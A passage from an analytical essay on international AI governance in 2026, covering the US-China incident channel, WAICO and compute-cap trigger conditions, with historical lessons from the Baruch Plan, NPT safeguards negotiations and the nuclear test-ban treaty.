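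The United States has its own partnership, Pax Silica, which concerns supply chains. In August, Reuters reported that American officials were preparing to tell dozens of countries they could not belong to both, according to the Financial Express. Kazakhstan belonged to both, and its president also signed the Call. In November, the United States and nine Pax Silica partners, including Japan, South Korea and Britain, agreed to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to the American broadcaster VOA (2026). A compute cap would need some of the same chip tracking used to stop smugglers. For now, the countries best placed to trace new chips are cooperating in a group that excludes China, whose spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

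### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The only new arrangement that includes both the United States and China is also the narrowest. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, each government published an account of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which match closely except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. Trump prefers to call all artificial intelligence "super intelligence". The difference could matter a great deal in a treaty, because researchers who want to ban superintelligence mean only systems far more capable than people.

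The announcements left out details the channel needed to work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents were serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for pre-release testing of advanced models. Days later VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the incident mechanism was not yet operating and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

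The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI. Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included that understanding. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad.

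Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit, which is due to take place in Miami on 14 and 15 December. АиФ's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports that Trump has said Xi will attend. Britain will hold the G20 presidency next, and Stanciuc reports that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement.

### What a waiting state would be waiting for

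If a government had passed a law in 2025 to cap training runs "once an international body for AI is operational", several bodies might have met that condition by December 2026.

| Body | Who takes part | Position in early December 2026 | Use for a compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institution suggested in the Call | UN members, if they create it | An idea to explore | Could set standards and enable verification |
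| UN scientific panel | Independent scientists | Publishing its findings | Can advise on risks |
| WAICO | 38 signatories, including China but not the United States | First summit held, entry into force unclear | Can coordinate national strategies |
| US-China dialogue and channel | The United States and China | Agreed, with the channel not operational in mid-November | Can exchange testing methods and warnings |

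WAICO might meet the wording of this law once its agreement is in force and its staff are at work. The cap would then take effect even though the government had learned nothing about what American or Chinese companies were training. If the law also required both the United States and China to be members, WAICO would no longer qualify, and the incident channel would come closest. But governments choose what to disclose through that channel, so it could not be relied on to reveal secret training runs. If the law required inspections as well, no existing body would qualify, and neither country has agreed to create one that would.

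A government that will not limit AI compute until a central UN inspectorate exists is therefore waiting mainly for Washington to change its policy, which better inspection equipment would not speed up. If the United States adopted this condition, it could postpone its own limit indefinitely by continuing to oppose the inspectorate. If Canada or Kenya adopted it, Washington and Beijing would each have a veto over when that country's limit began.

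A more useful condition would specify the checks and the participants but not the form of the institution. For example, a cap could begin when the United States and China each admit the other's inspectors to every data centre above 10 megawatts. A bilateral arrangement like the one Scher and colleagues propose could satisfy this condition, even if the United States never accepted a global regulator. If the limit instead took effect automatically after a deadline, the government would be limiting itself alone if no inspectors were ready. A deadline would therefore suit reporting duties or a licence system much better than a strict cap.

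### Whether modest bodies shorten the wait

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Simon Chesterman and Wendy Hall (2026), who both worked on the UN advisory body that preceded the scientific panel, urge governments to start small. They propose an international agency that would collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reports, and help governments build up their regulators, but would not license every model. Willing states could begin without a universal treaty and build on the existing network of national AI institutes. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but would start without them if necessary.

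Some of this work would remove obstacles. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, called at the Security Council for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A common definition could help the United States and China decide when to use their channel. Amodei asked the same meeting for systems that let states assess advanced models and verify each other's commitments. If engineers and inspectors developed those systems now, governments that later agreed on a limit could put it into effect sooner.

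The opinion article in The Indian Express describes a less encouraging precedent in cyber security. A UN group of government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. The next round of talks ended in deadlock, and the General Assembly then set up two rival tracks, one sponsored by Russia and the other backed by the United States. Both reaffirmed the same 11 norms in 2021. The UN now has a permanent mechanism for cyber security, but the norms are still not binding. At its recent pace of growth, training compute would double 22 times in the 11 years it took to produce them.

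According to the article, the norms still had some value because they gave governments a common language and a habit of consultation. The article recommends binding national laws where the leading laboratories operate and compute-based inspections for the most capable systems. A consultative body fits into that plan as one of several parts, but it becomes a substitute for the others if governments cite it as a reason not to adopt them.

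The United States has already used the argument in this way. Kratsios told the Security Council that international bodies should be sharing best practices to build domestic capacity, "not establishing a global regulatory scheme", as quoted in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Leaders who signed the Call could also cite their signatures when voters ask what they have done about AI. That doesn't prove that the same governments would have accepted stricter duties without the panel, the channel and the Call. The Trump administration opposed global regulation long before the Call.

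Competition between the bodies is a separate danger. If the United States makes countries choose between Pax Silica and WAICO, each group may develop its own standards and loyal members, and merging the groups into one inspectorate could take longer than founding a new one. States in more than one group, such as Kazakhstan, could reduce this risk by pressing each group to adopt the same definitions.

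The new bodies will save more time if they take on the work that verification requires. The nuclear test-ban organisation has built a monitoring network although its treaty has still not entered into force, which shows that inspectors can prepare while some governments remain uncommitted. The UN panel, WAICO and the US-China channel have no comparable task for compute. The Call's signatories could begin one among themselves by registering their large data centres, exchanging the registers and letting each other's officials count the chips. They would not need permission from Washington or Beijing, and the exercise would show whether governments that support an inspectorate in principle will accept inspectors at home.

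## The Baruch Plan of 1946: an international authority before disarmament

Governments argued over a similar choice in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That June, it offered to give up its bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear energy everywhere. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled afterwards. The talks were still deadlocked in August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

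### Agreement on stages, but not on their content

The American and Soviet governments had already accepted that control would come in stages. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime research, proposed that countries first share basic science, then admit inspectors while gradually exchanging information about raw materials and facilities. In the last stage, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, reports that the Soviet Union agreed to the principle of stages in Moscow that December. In return, the planned UN Atomic Energy Commission would have close ties to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly created the commission in January 1946.

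A committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, then asked a group of consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to design a control system. The consultants wanted to leave the stages to the negotiations because they thought writing distrust of other countries into the plan was bad tactics. Bush and other committee members insisted on a section about the stages. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept large armies, so Bush feared that giving up the bomb in a single step would leave the Soviet Union militarily superior.

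The State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946) has a section on the transition to international control, but it sets no date for the end of bomb production. In his covering letter, Acheson explained that the United States would not have to stop making bombs when it proposed the plan, or even when the international agency opened.

### The American plan

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. In his speech of 14 June, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and would license and inspect the rest. This would make inspection easier, because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, and inspectors who found anyone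 else running one would not have to work out its purpose.

Baruch estimated that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing one of the Authority's plants, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted punishment to be swift and certain, and proposed that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it.

The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining know-how only when the control system had been "put into effective operation". Baruch did not define this condition. The commission's majority later said that disposal should come at the stage that would "clearly signify to the world" that the safeguards protected everyone. Neither statement was precise enough for a Soviet official to tell whether American disarmament would take two years or twenty.

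### The Soviet reply

On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed a convention that would ban the use, production and storage of atomic weapons. Within three months of it taking effect, members would have to destroy their stocks, and within six they would have to pass laws to punish violators. He also proposed two committees, one to organise the exchange of scientific information and the other to study ways of ensuring compliance. The ban would not depend on what the second committee achieved, and the Security Council veto would stay.

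The UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948) records Gromyko still defending this order two years later. He argued that control made no sense until governments had decided what it was for, and that its only possible purpose was to enforce a ban. He answered the objection that a country might break the ban in secret by saying that it applied to any treaty.

This was a weak answer for weapons that could destroy a city. Baruch had already told the commission that simple promises to renounce weapons had failed before. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" and said it obscured the basic issue of inspection. The ban would also have required far more of the United States, the only country with bombs to destroy.

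### What each side would have held at every stage

The table shows the position each country would have been in if the process had broken down at a given point. The American plan did not specify every stage, so its rows follow the order that Baruch and the consultants implied.

| Point reached | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| **American plan:** treaty ratified | Bombs, plants and freedom to make more bombs | No bombs, and a secret programme |
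| Survey of uranium and thorium | The same | No bombs, and its ore deposits known to the Authority |
| Authority takes over dangerous plants | Existing bombs, with the plants still on American soil | No bombs, with foreign inspectors in the country |
| Control in effective operation | No bombs, but experience of making them | No bombs and no such experience |
| **Soviet plan:** convention in force | Bombs for up to three months | No bombs, and a secret programme that nobody inspects |
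| After three months | No bombs, but plants and experience | The same secret programme, now illegal, and large armies |
| Control agreed, if it ever is | No bombs, and whatever inspection both accept | No bombs, and whatever inspection both accept |

Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have borne most of the early risk. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, objected that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The plan asked it to give up both at the start, while the United States kept its bombs, bombers and bases and decided whether to continue. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, which studies the talks for lessons for AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a "hidden U.S. veto". Washington could have learned a great deal from the survey and then abandoned the process before giving up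 much.

The Soviet plan shifted the risk to the United States. Once the Americans had destroyed their bombs, nothing would have obliged Moscow to accept inspectors, and according to Wu the Soviet Union itself recognised that a second agreement might never follow. But the Americans would still have had the plants and the people who had built the first bombs, and they might also have had the nuclear fuel. When Soviet negotiators proposed in 1947 to require the destruction of all weapons, they did not say what should happen to the fuel inside. The American representative considered that fuel the real danger.

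Smaller, matched steps would have exposed each side less. For example, the United States could have dismantled some of its bombs each time the Soviet Union opened a group of mines. But American secrecy made even this difficult. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the United States had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and revealing how few it had would have helped the Soviet Union.

### The December vote and the Soviet concessions

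The commission's scientific committee reported in the autumn that it had found no technical reason to think control impossible. On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, the report mainly recommended that a single treaty contain both the ban and the controls, that no country be able to veto punishment, and that the commission decide when each stage was complete.

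That last provision gave Moscow another reason for distrust. Ten of the commission's 12 members had just backed the American plan, and the same majority would have decided when the United States had to disarm. The report still needed the Security Council's approval, which the Soviet Union could block. The council sent the matter back to the commission in March 1947.

Soviet negotiators had meanwhile given some ground on inspection. In July 1946 Gromyko had said its importance was greatly exaggerated, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, describes the later shift. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his country's position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. In November Stalin approved Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov's proposal for permanent international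 control with special inspection bodies. On the day of the December vote, Gromyko accepted that these bodies could take some decisions by majority, so one country could not have vetoed their routine work.

In the later talks, the Soviet Union accepted periodic inspections of declared plants but refused to have inspectors stationed permanently on its territory. According to Wu, the majority complained that the Soviet proposals virtually ignored undeclared plants. The concessions therefore did little to address the violations that most worried the United States.

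The Soviet Union also changed its position on the order, proposing in October 1948 that a convention banning atomic weapons and a convention on control take effect simultaneously, much like the joint start in some AI proposals. The General Assembly instead endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6. The talks continued without result until November 1949, three months after the Soviet test.

### How much the order explains

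The offer of a simultaneous start did not revive the talks, because the two sides still disagreed about who would own nuclear plants and how far inspectors could go. The order was therefore probably not the main obstacle, and much of the failure must have had other causes.

The strongest is that Stalin was determined to have a bomb. He had launched a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, and it benefited from [secrets stolen from Los Alamos](), the American weapons laboratory. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. But he added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up atomic weapons either, so Stalin may have wanted a bomb partly because he expected the Americans to keep theirs. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Stalin was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He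 does not seem to have feared an arms race, which suggests that he saw the choice more as a prisoner's dilemma than an assurance game.

American leaders were not eager to disarm either. Truman wrote to Baruch in July 1946 that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure others could not arm. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 his administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control, and that both it and the Soviet Union were negotiating for propaganda.

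The veto received far more attention at the time. Kihss described it as the only major point of disagreement in the December report. Yet critics such as Wallace pointed out that the veto would hardly matter once a country had broken the treaty, since the others could respond without the Security Council's permission, even by going to war. Wu suggests that Baruch's insistence on this point may have kept him from exploring the Soviet offer of majority voting. The dispute made compromise harder, but resolving it would still have left open when the United States would give up its bombs.

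Secrecy is a better explanation, and it is closely tied to the order of inspection and disarmament. Inspectors who could find a hidden Soviet bomb programme could also find targets for an American attack, and some American generals and writers favoured a preventive war in those years. Inspection was therefore most dangerous for the Soviet Union while the United States still had bombs, which was when the American plan called for it to begin. Washington also had secrets to protect, including an effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium. If both countries had disarmed before inspectors arrived, Moscow would have had less to fear from them, but Washington would have had no assurance that Moscow had stopped its programme.

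The American nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946 explain much less. They may have made American promises look insincere, as Wu suggests, but Gromyko had presented his rival plan before the tests.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. They think that better policymaking would probably not have changed the outcome, and that success would have required very different circumstances, such as a rough balance of both nuclear and conventional forces. The order of steps was an obstacle because it decided which country would be exposed and for how long. But a fairer sequence would probably not have been enough while Stalin wanted a bomb and Truman wanted to keep the American arsenal.

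### Who gained from waiting

No interim rule limited the United States or the Soviet Union during the talks, which at first seemed to benefit the United States. It kept building bombs and had more than 100 by 1949. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was too backward to catch up quickly, and one American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956.

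In September 1944, Bush and the chemist James Conant had warned that other countries could catch up within four years. The first Soviet test came four years after Hiroshima. The United States had helped by publishing an official account of its project in August 1945. The historian Michael Gordin, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, writes that the account revealed the scale of the effort and hinted at which methods might work.

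Waiting suited the Soviet Union, the follower, for a different reason. Under the American plan, it would have had to open its programme to inspectors before it had a bomb. During the stalemate it could keep working in secret, and each year brought it closer to having an arsenal to bargain with. The United States had the most to offer while it was the only nuclear power, but it was then under the least pressure to make major concessions. Each government could prefer the stalemate to the other's terms, even though it led to an arms race that had produced more than 10,000 bombs by 1959.

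Zaidi and Dafoe are cautious about applying this to AI because they are studying a single episode, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones. They also point out that private companies develop most AI, that the technology is already widespread, and that nuclear activities are easier to verify. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but nobody has identified a similar point at which more capable AI stops being useful. A country that leads in AI may therefore see no natural point to stop and bargain.

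But China already has advanced AI, so it trails the United States by much less than the Soviet Union did in 1946. This might make an even exchange easier to design. Wallace's objection would still apply to a deal that required China to declare all its data centres while American companies went on training larger models. The joint ban drafted by Scher and colleagues largely avoids this problem, because it would bind both countries from the first day.

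## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: ratification held back until inspections were agreed

West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), but refused to ratify it until they knew how international inspectors would work in their nuclear plants. Japan did much the same. The talks on the Baruch Plan had ended without a commitment, but the five European countries ratified the NPT in May 1975 and Japan followed in June 1976.

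### An inspectorate with little to inspect

President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953. In October 1956, 81 nations approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and it took effect on 29 July 1957. David Fischer, a South African diplomat who helped draft the statute and then worked there until 1982, recalls that for several years the agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". Safeguards are the records, reports and inspections that show whether a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

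Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* describes how slowly the agency's powers grew. Its board approved its first safeguards, which covered only small reactors, in January 1961. Inspectors had to give at least a week's notice, and the host government could choose their route. They made their first inspection in 1962, at a research reactor in Norway. The Soviet Union opposed the system until 1963, then backed it, mainly because it was worried about West Germany's nuclear programme. By June 1970 the board had approved agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors.

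Most of Western Europe stayed outside this system. France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries had their own nuclear inspectorate, Euratom. In 1958 the United States agreed to cooperate with Euratom under Euratom's own safeguards, despite angry protests from the head of the IAEA. Critics called this self-inspection, but the State Department cared more about binding West Germany to its neighbours.

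### Article III and its deadlines

American and Soviet negotiators had settled most of the NPT by 1967, but they had not agreed on who would carry out inspections. Bunn (2006), an American negotiator who helped break the deadlock, describes it in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*. The Soviet Union insisted on IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which already had nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy objected, partly because some of those inspectors might be Soviet citizens.

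An American official suggested treating Euratom's inspectors like a company's bookkeepers and the IAEA's like outside accountants who check the books. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, made this possible with wording that let states accept safeguards "either individually or together with other states". Neither delegation had permission to change its position, so each told its government that the new draft came from the other side.

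The resulting Article III requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities, under an agreement with the IAEA. It also forbids members to supply nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons unless that material is under safeguards.

The treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968. It entered into force on 5 March 1970, after the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other signatories had ratified it, according to the American depositary's record, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2003). Under the treaty text published by the IAEA, the first members had 180 days from entry into force to begin negotiating their inspection agreements, and 18 months from the start of talks to bring them into force. A country that began talks on the last permitted day, 1 September 1970, therefore had until 1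 March 1972. Countries that ratified later had to begin talks by the day they ratified.

None of these deadlines applied to a country that had signed the treaty but not ratified it. If West Germany had ratified first, it would have had 18 months to reach an agreement while already bound by the treaty. By negotiating first, it could take longer and refuse to ratify if it disliked the terms. According to Bunn, this gave the Euratom countries enough leverage to protect their inspectorate.

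The treaty did not settle what inspectors could do. In April 1970 the IAEA's board set up a committee to draft a model agreement, and 48 states took part between June 1970 and March 1971. Any member of the agency could join, so countries that had not ratified the NPT helped write its inspection rules.

### What West Germany and its neighbours feared

Even signature had depended on Euratom for some of these governments. In July 1968, according to NZPA-Reuter's *More Will Sign Soon*, Italy and the Benelux countries told their allies they would sign once the European atomic commission gave clearance. West Germany signed on 28 November 1969 and handed over a statement of its conditions, which IALANA's *Vorbehalte der Bundesregierung bei Unterzeichnung des NPT 1975* (2020) reproduces. It would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had concluded an agreement that was compatible with Euratom's founding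 treaty and met four requirements:

- Verification would not interfere with Euratom's work.
- Safeguards would apply only to nuclear material, and inspectors would check its flow at certain strategic points.
- Each country would decide for itself which equipment the treaty's export rules covered.
- The costs would not fall unfairly on countries without nuclear weapons.

The governments' main worries were commercial. Fischer (2007) explains that inspectors might learn industrial secrets, while American, British and French competitors would face no compulsory inspections. West Germany also wanted to keep its right to enrich uranium and to extract plutonium from used fuel, both of which can be used in a weapons programme. Bunn adds that West Germany and Italy had doubts about giving up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday, although West Germany had renounced manufacturing them in 1954.

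The model agreement of 1971 largely met these concerns. On routine visits, inspectors would check only nuclear material, at agreed points in plants that the government had declared. But the United States and the Soviet Union made sure that the IAEA could take its own measurements instead of relying on national records.

### The agreement of April 1973

Euratom's members still had to agree on what to ask for. France delayed the talks by demanding that Euratom exempt it from inspections, because it feared that the IAEA would gain influence over French plants through Euratom. The ministers approved a negotiating directive on 20 December 1971, nine months after the model agreement was ready. They wanted Euratom to apply the treaty's safeguards itself, with the IAEA limited to spot checks. The IAEA's negotiators refused because the treaty offered no basis for this.

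The two sides signed a compromise on 5 April 1973. Both inspectorates would apply safeguards, and a protocol set out how they would work together. *1973 Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands* (Centre for International Law, 2019) contains the full text, which addresses the European concerns in some detail.

| Concern | What the agreement provides |
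|---|---|
| Duplicate inspections | IAEA inspectors visit at the same time as Euratom's and only observe them when that is enough |
| Too many visits | Agreed estimates for each plant set the maximum inspection effort in normal conditions |
| Unwelcome inspectors | Euratom can object to individuals, but the IAEA's board may act if repeated refusals impede inspections |
| Industrial secrets | The IAEA must protect them, and can examine sensitive designs at Euratom's premises without taking copies |

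The IAEA kept its right to make independent measurements. Its inspectors could also do more than observe Euratom's inspectors if they found an urgent, unforeseen need. The agency justified the special terms on technical grounds. Fischer later called this justification "a convenient fiction", because the terms' real purpose was to get West Germany and the others to ratify.

Ratification took two more years. In January 1975, a Japanese foreign ministry memo (Wilson Center Digital Archive, *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)*, 1975) reported that the West German and Dutch parliaments had finished their approval procedures, but that Italy's approval was running late. All five countries deposited their ratifications in London on 2 May 1975 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 1976). Because they ratified together,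 none was bound before the others, but those that were ready early had to wait for the rest.

### Japan waits for the same terms

Japan signed the treaty on 3 February 1970. It made ratification conditional on inspections that were not substantially less favourable than those in other countries, especially Euratom's members. Those members had no finished agreement for Japan to match until April 1973.

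In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan with the same methods and effort it would use for Euratom, if Japan built a national system as effective as Euratom's. The two sides called their talks "preliminary", and the agency accepted that they did not start the 18-month time limit.

Even then, Japan took another two and a half years to ratify. Takeda's *Japan and the Creation of the NPT Regime* shows from government documents that much of the remaining opposition within the ruling party concerned national security. Some opponents wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons, and others wanted firmer American protection. An inspection agreement could not satisfy either group. The foreign ministry warned in a memo that ratification would need a wider political decision even if talks with the IAEA succeeded.

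Prime Minister Takeo Miki announced in January 1975 that he was determined to ratify the treaty. His government submitted it to parliament that April, but resistance in his party delayed approval until the following year. Japan ratified on 8 June 1976. Its inspection agreement took effect on 2 December 1977, six days before the Article III deadline.

The table gives the main dates for three of the six countries. The dates come from IAEA and United Nations treaty records and a list kept by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency.

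| Step | West Germany | Italy | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed the NPT | 28 November 1969 | 28 January 1969 | 3 February 1970 |
| Settled the terms of inspection | 5 April 1973 | 5 April 1973 | November 1973, in principle |
| Ratified | 2 May 1975 | 2 May 1975 | 8 June 1976 |
| Inspection agreement in force | 21 February 1977 | 21 February 1977 | 2 December 1977 |

### Why the wait ended

The IAEA already existed and had years of practice by the time West Germany set its condition, so the waiting countries only had to settle how it would treat them. Nobody had to found an inspectorate, pay for its first staff or persuade the great powers to accept the idea.

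West Germany's condition was also specific. It named the two organisations that had to agree and listed what their agreement should contain, whereas Baruch had never defined the "effective operation" that would trigger American disarmament. West Germany still had some room for judgement, since a phrase such as "unfair burdens" can mean many things. But once Euratom and the IAEA had signed, it could not easily have claimed that nothing had changed.

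The waiting countries could do much to bring about the inspection agreement they were waiting for, because they sat on the committee that wrote the model agreement and belonged to the organisation that negotiated the final one. They still needed the IAEA's consent, and the French delay shows that a partner could hold up the process. But the governments best placed to block a deal mostly wanted one. The Soviet Union, for instance, could get international inspectors into West Germany only if West Germany joined the treaty.

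Finally, the NPT was already in force for other countries, so staying out had disadvantages. According to Fischer, Article III's supply rule meant in practice that the United States could no longer legally fuel Belgian, Italian and West German reactors until those countries ratified and accepted full inspections. The Japanese memo describes a less strict rule, under which Washington could suspend deliveries of enriched uranium. It still cites the threat to Japan's fuel as a strong reason to ratify, along with the chance to take full part in the treaty's first review conference in May 1975.

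If the treaty had needed West Germany's ratification to enter into force, West Germany would have had more leverage, because the other countries would have had to wait for it, and less reason to hurry, because no member would have been bound by the supply rule. Instead, the other countries went ahead and made special terms for the latecomers, which had much smaller drawbacks than holding up the whole treaty.

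### What the wait cost

If the five European countries had ratified by the time the treaty entered into force, their inspection agreement would have been due by March 1972. It took effect almost five years later, on 21 February 1977, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Belgium, Denmark*. Some details for important plants were not settled until March 1979.

Some restraints still applied during these years. Euratom's inspectors kept working, and West Germany remained bound by its 1954 promise not to manufacture nuclear weapons. Almost all of Japan's nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards through older agreements with its suppliers. The main loss was independent assurance about Western Europe, since the Soviet Union and other outsiders had to trust inspectors who worked for the countries they were inspecting.

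The countries with nuclear weapons accepted no comparable limit. The United States and Britain addressed some of the commercial complaints by offering to open civilian plants to the IAEA. But the American agreement took effect only on 9 December 1980, according to the U.S. State Department's *Agreement Between The United States of America*, and it did not restrict American weapons. West Germany and Japan could tolerate this inequality partly because they relied on American protection. They were bargaining over how inspectors would treat them, not waiting for proof that a military rival had stopped. The case is therefore weak evidence that two rivals would give up a weapon once inspections were ready.

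The concessions also affected countries that had not asked for them. Iraq ratified the treaty in October 1969, and its inspections followed the same general model. In 1991 the world learned that Iraq had an extensive nuclear weapons programme that the IAEA had missed. Fischer considers two of the limits adopted to win over the industrial countries "crucial": routine inspections covered only declared plants, and only agreed points within them.

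A stricter model might have kept West Germany and Japan out of the treaty. The older safeguards had covered even less, since they applied only to particular plants and materials. The 1971 model also let the IAEA's board call for special inspections with wider access, but inspectors routinely saw only what Iraq declared, so they had little chance of finding grounds for one. After the discovery, the agency began a fundamental review of its safeguards so that it could monitor nuclear activities across a whole country, including undeclared ones.

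## The nuclear test ban: a working organisation without a treaty in force

West Germany and Japan took about six years to ratify the NPT, but the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has gone thirty years without the ratifications it needs to enter into force. Each member would undertake "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3. According to SIPRI's *'Unfinished business' on the anniversary of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 71 states signed on the first day it was open for signature, including all five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China). Although the ban still has no legal force, a staffed organisation in Vienna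 monitors the whole world for nuclear explosions, and testing has almost stopped.

### How 44 states acquired a veto

The treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its second annex have ratified it (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later the comprehensive test ban treaty ctbt*, 2026). Johnson's *Unfinished Business* (2009), a history by a researcher who reported on the Geneva talks from start to finish, describes how negotiators arrived at such a demanding rule. For two years they gave little thought to how the treaty would take effect, because negotiators of earlier treaties had settled it easily at the end.

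The first proposals were much less strict. Japan suggested requiring ratification by any 30 states, and Australia and Indonesia suggested 60. Sweden proposed 40, including the five nuclear powers, and the United States also regarded ratification by those five as the minimum.

Britain, Russia and China also wanted to require ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan before the treaty could take effect. These three had nuclear programmes and had stayed out of the NPT, and supporters of a strict rule saw the test ban mainly as a way to stop the bomb from spreading. The British ambassador argued that requiring only a set number of ratifications would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would join. China also did not want India to become a serious nuclear competitor. Russia may have feared that China would stay out if India did. British officials apparently calculated that a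 strict rule would reassure Pakistan, which would then sign and leave India isolated. Egypt and other Arab states wanted to bind Israel.

A rule that openly named the eight countries would have seemed to grant India, Israel and Pakistan the status of nuclear powers, so negotiators looked for a neutral description that covered them all. In May 1996 the Dutch chairman, Jaap Ramaker, proposed a list of 37 states that would host certain monitoring facilities. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the planned network. The final list consists of the members of the negotiating conference that, according to IAEA records, had nuclear power or research reactors. It gave a veto to 36 countries besides the eight, including Bangladesh, Chile and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

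Negotiators considered several ways to keep a holdout from blocking the treaty. The United States suggested a conference that could waive the requirement after two years, provided the five nuclear powers had ratified. Austria proposed letting states that had ratified apply the treaty provisionally among themselves. American officials objected that a provisional treaty would lack full legal force, so nobody could inspect a suspected test site without the cooperation of the suspected state.

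Ramaker kept a strict clause because he feared that Russia and China would reject any draft without one. Johnson doubts that Russia would have rejected a draft with a looser one. A former American official recalled a Russian memo proposing that the five nuclear powers conclude the treaty among themselves if the conference failed, which suggests that Russia could have accepted a less strict clause.

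India was clearly the country most likely to refuse, because it would not accept limits on its nuclear programme unless the nuclear powers committed to a timetable for disarmament. In June 1996 the American analyst George Perkovich warned the negotiators that if India was unlikely to join, requiring it to do so was "self defeating". India then blocked the text at the conference, which works by consensus, and Australia took the text to the General Assembly with 127 co-sponsors.

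### The nine missing ratifications

By September 2026, 179 countries had ratified the treaty, but nine of the 44 had not, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | United States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel |
| Never signed | India, Pakistan, North Korea |
| Ratified in 2000, revoked ratification in 2023 | Russia |

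The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48, and the first Trump administration announced that it would not seek ratification. Russia cited the American position as its reason for revoking its own ratification. So states can drop out while a treaty is waiting to enter into force, and this one requires all 44 states to be in at the same time.

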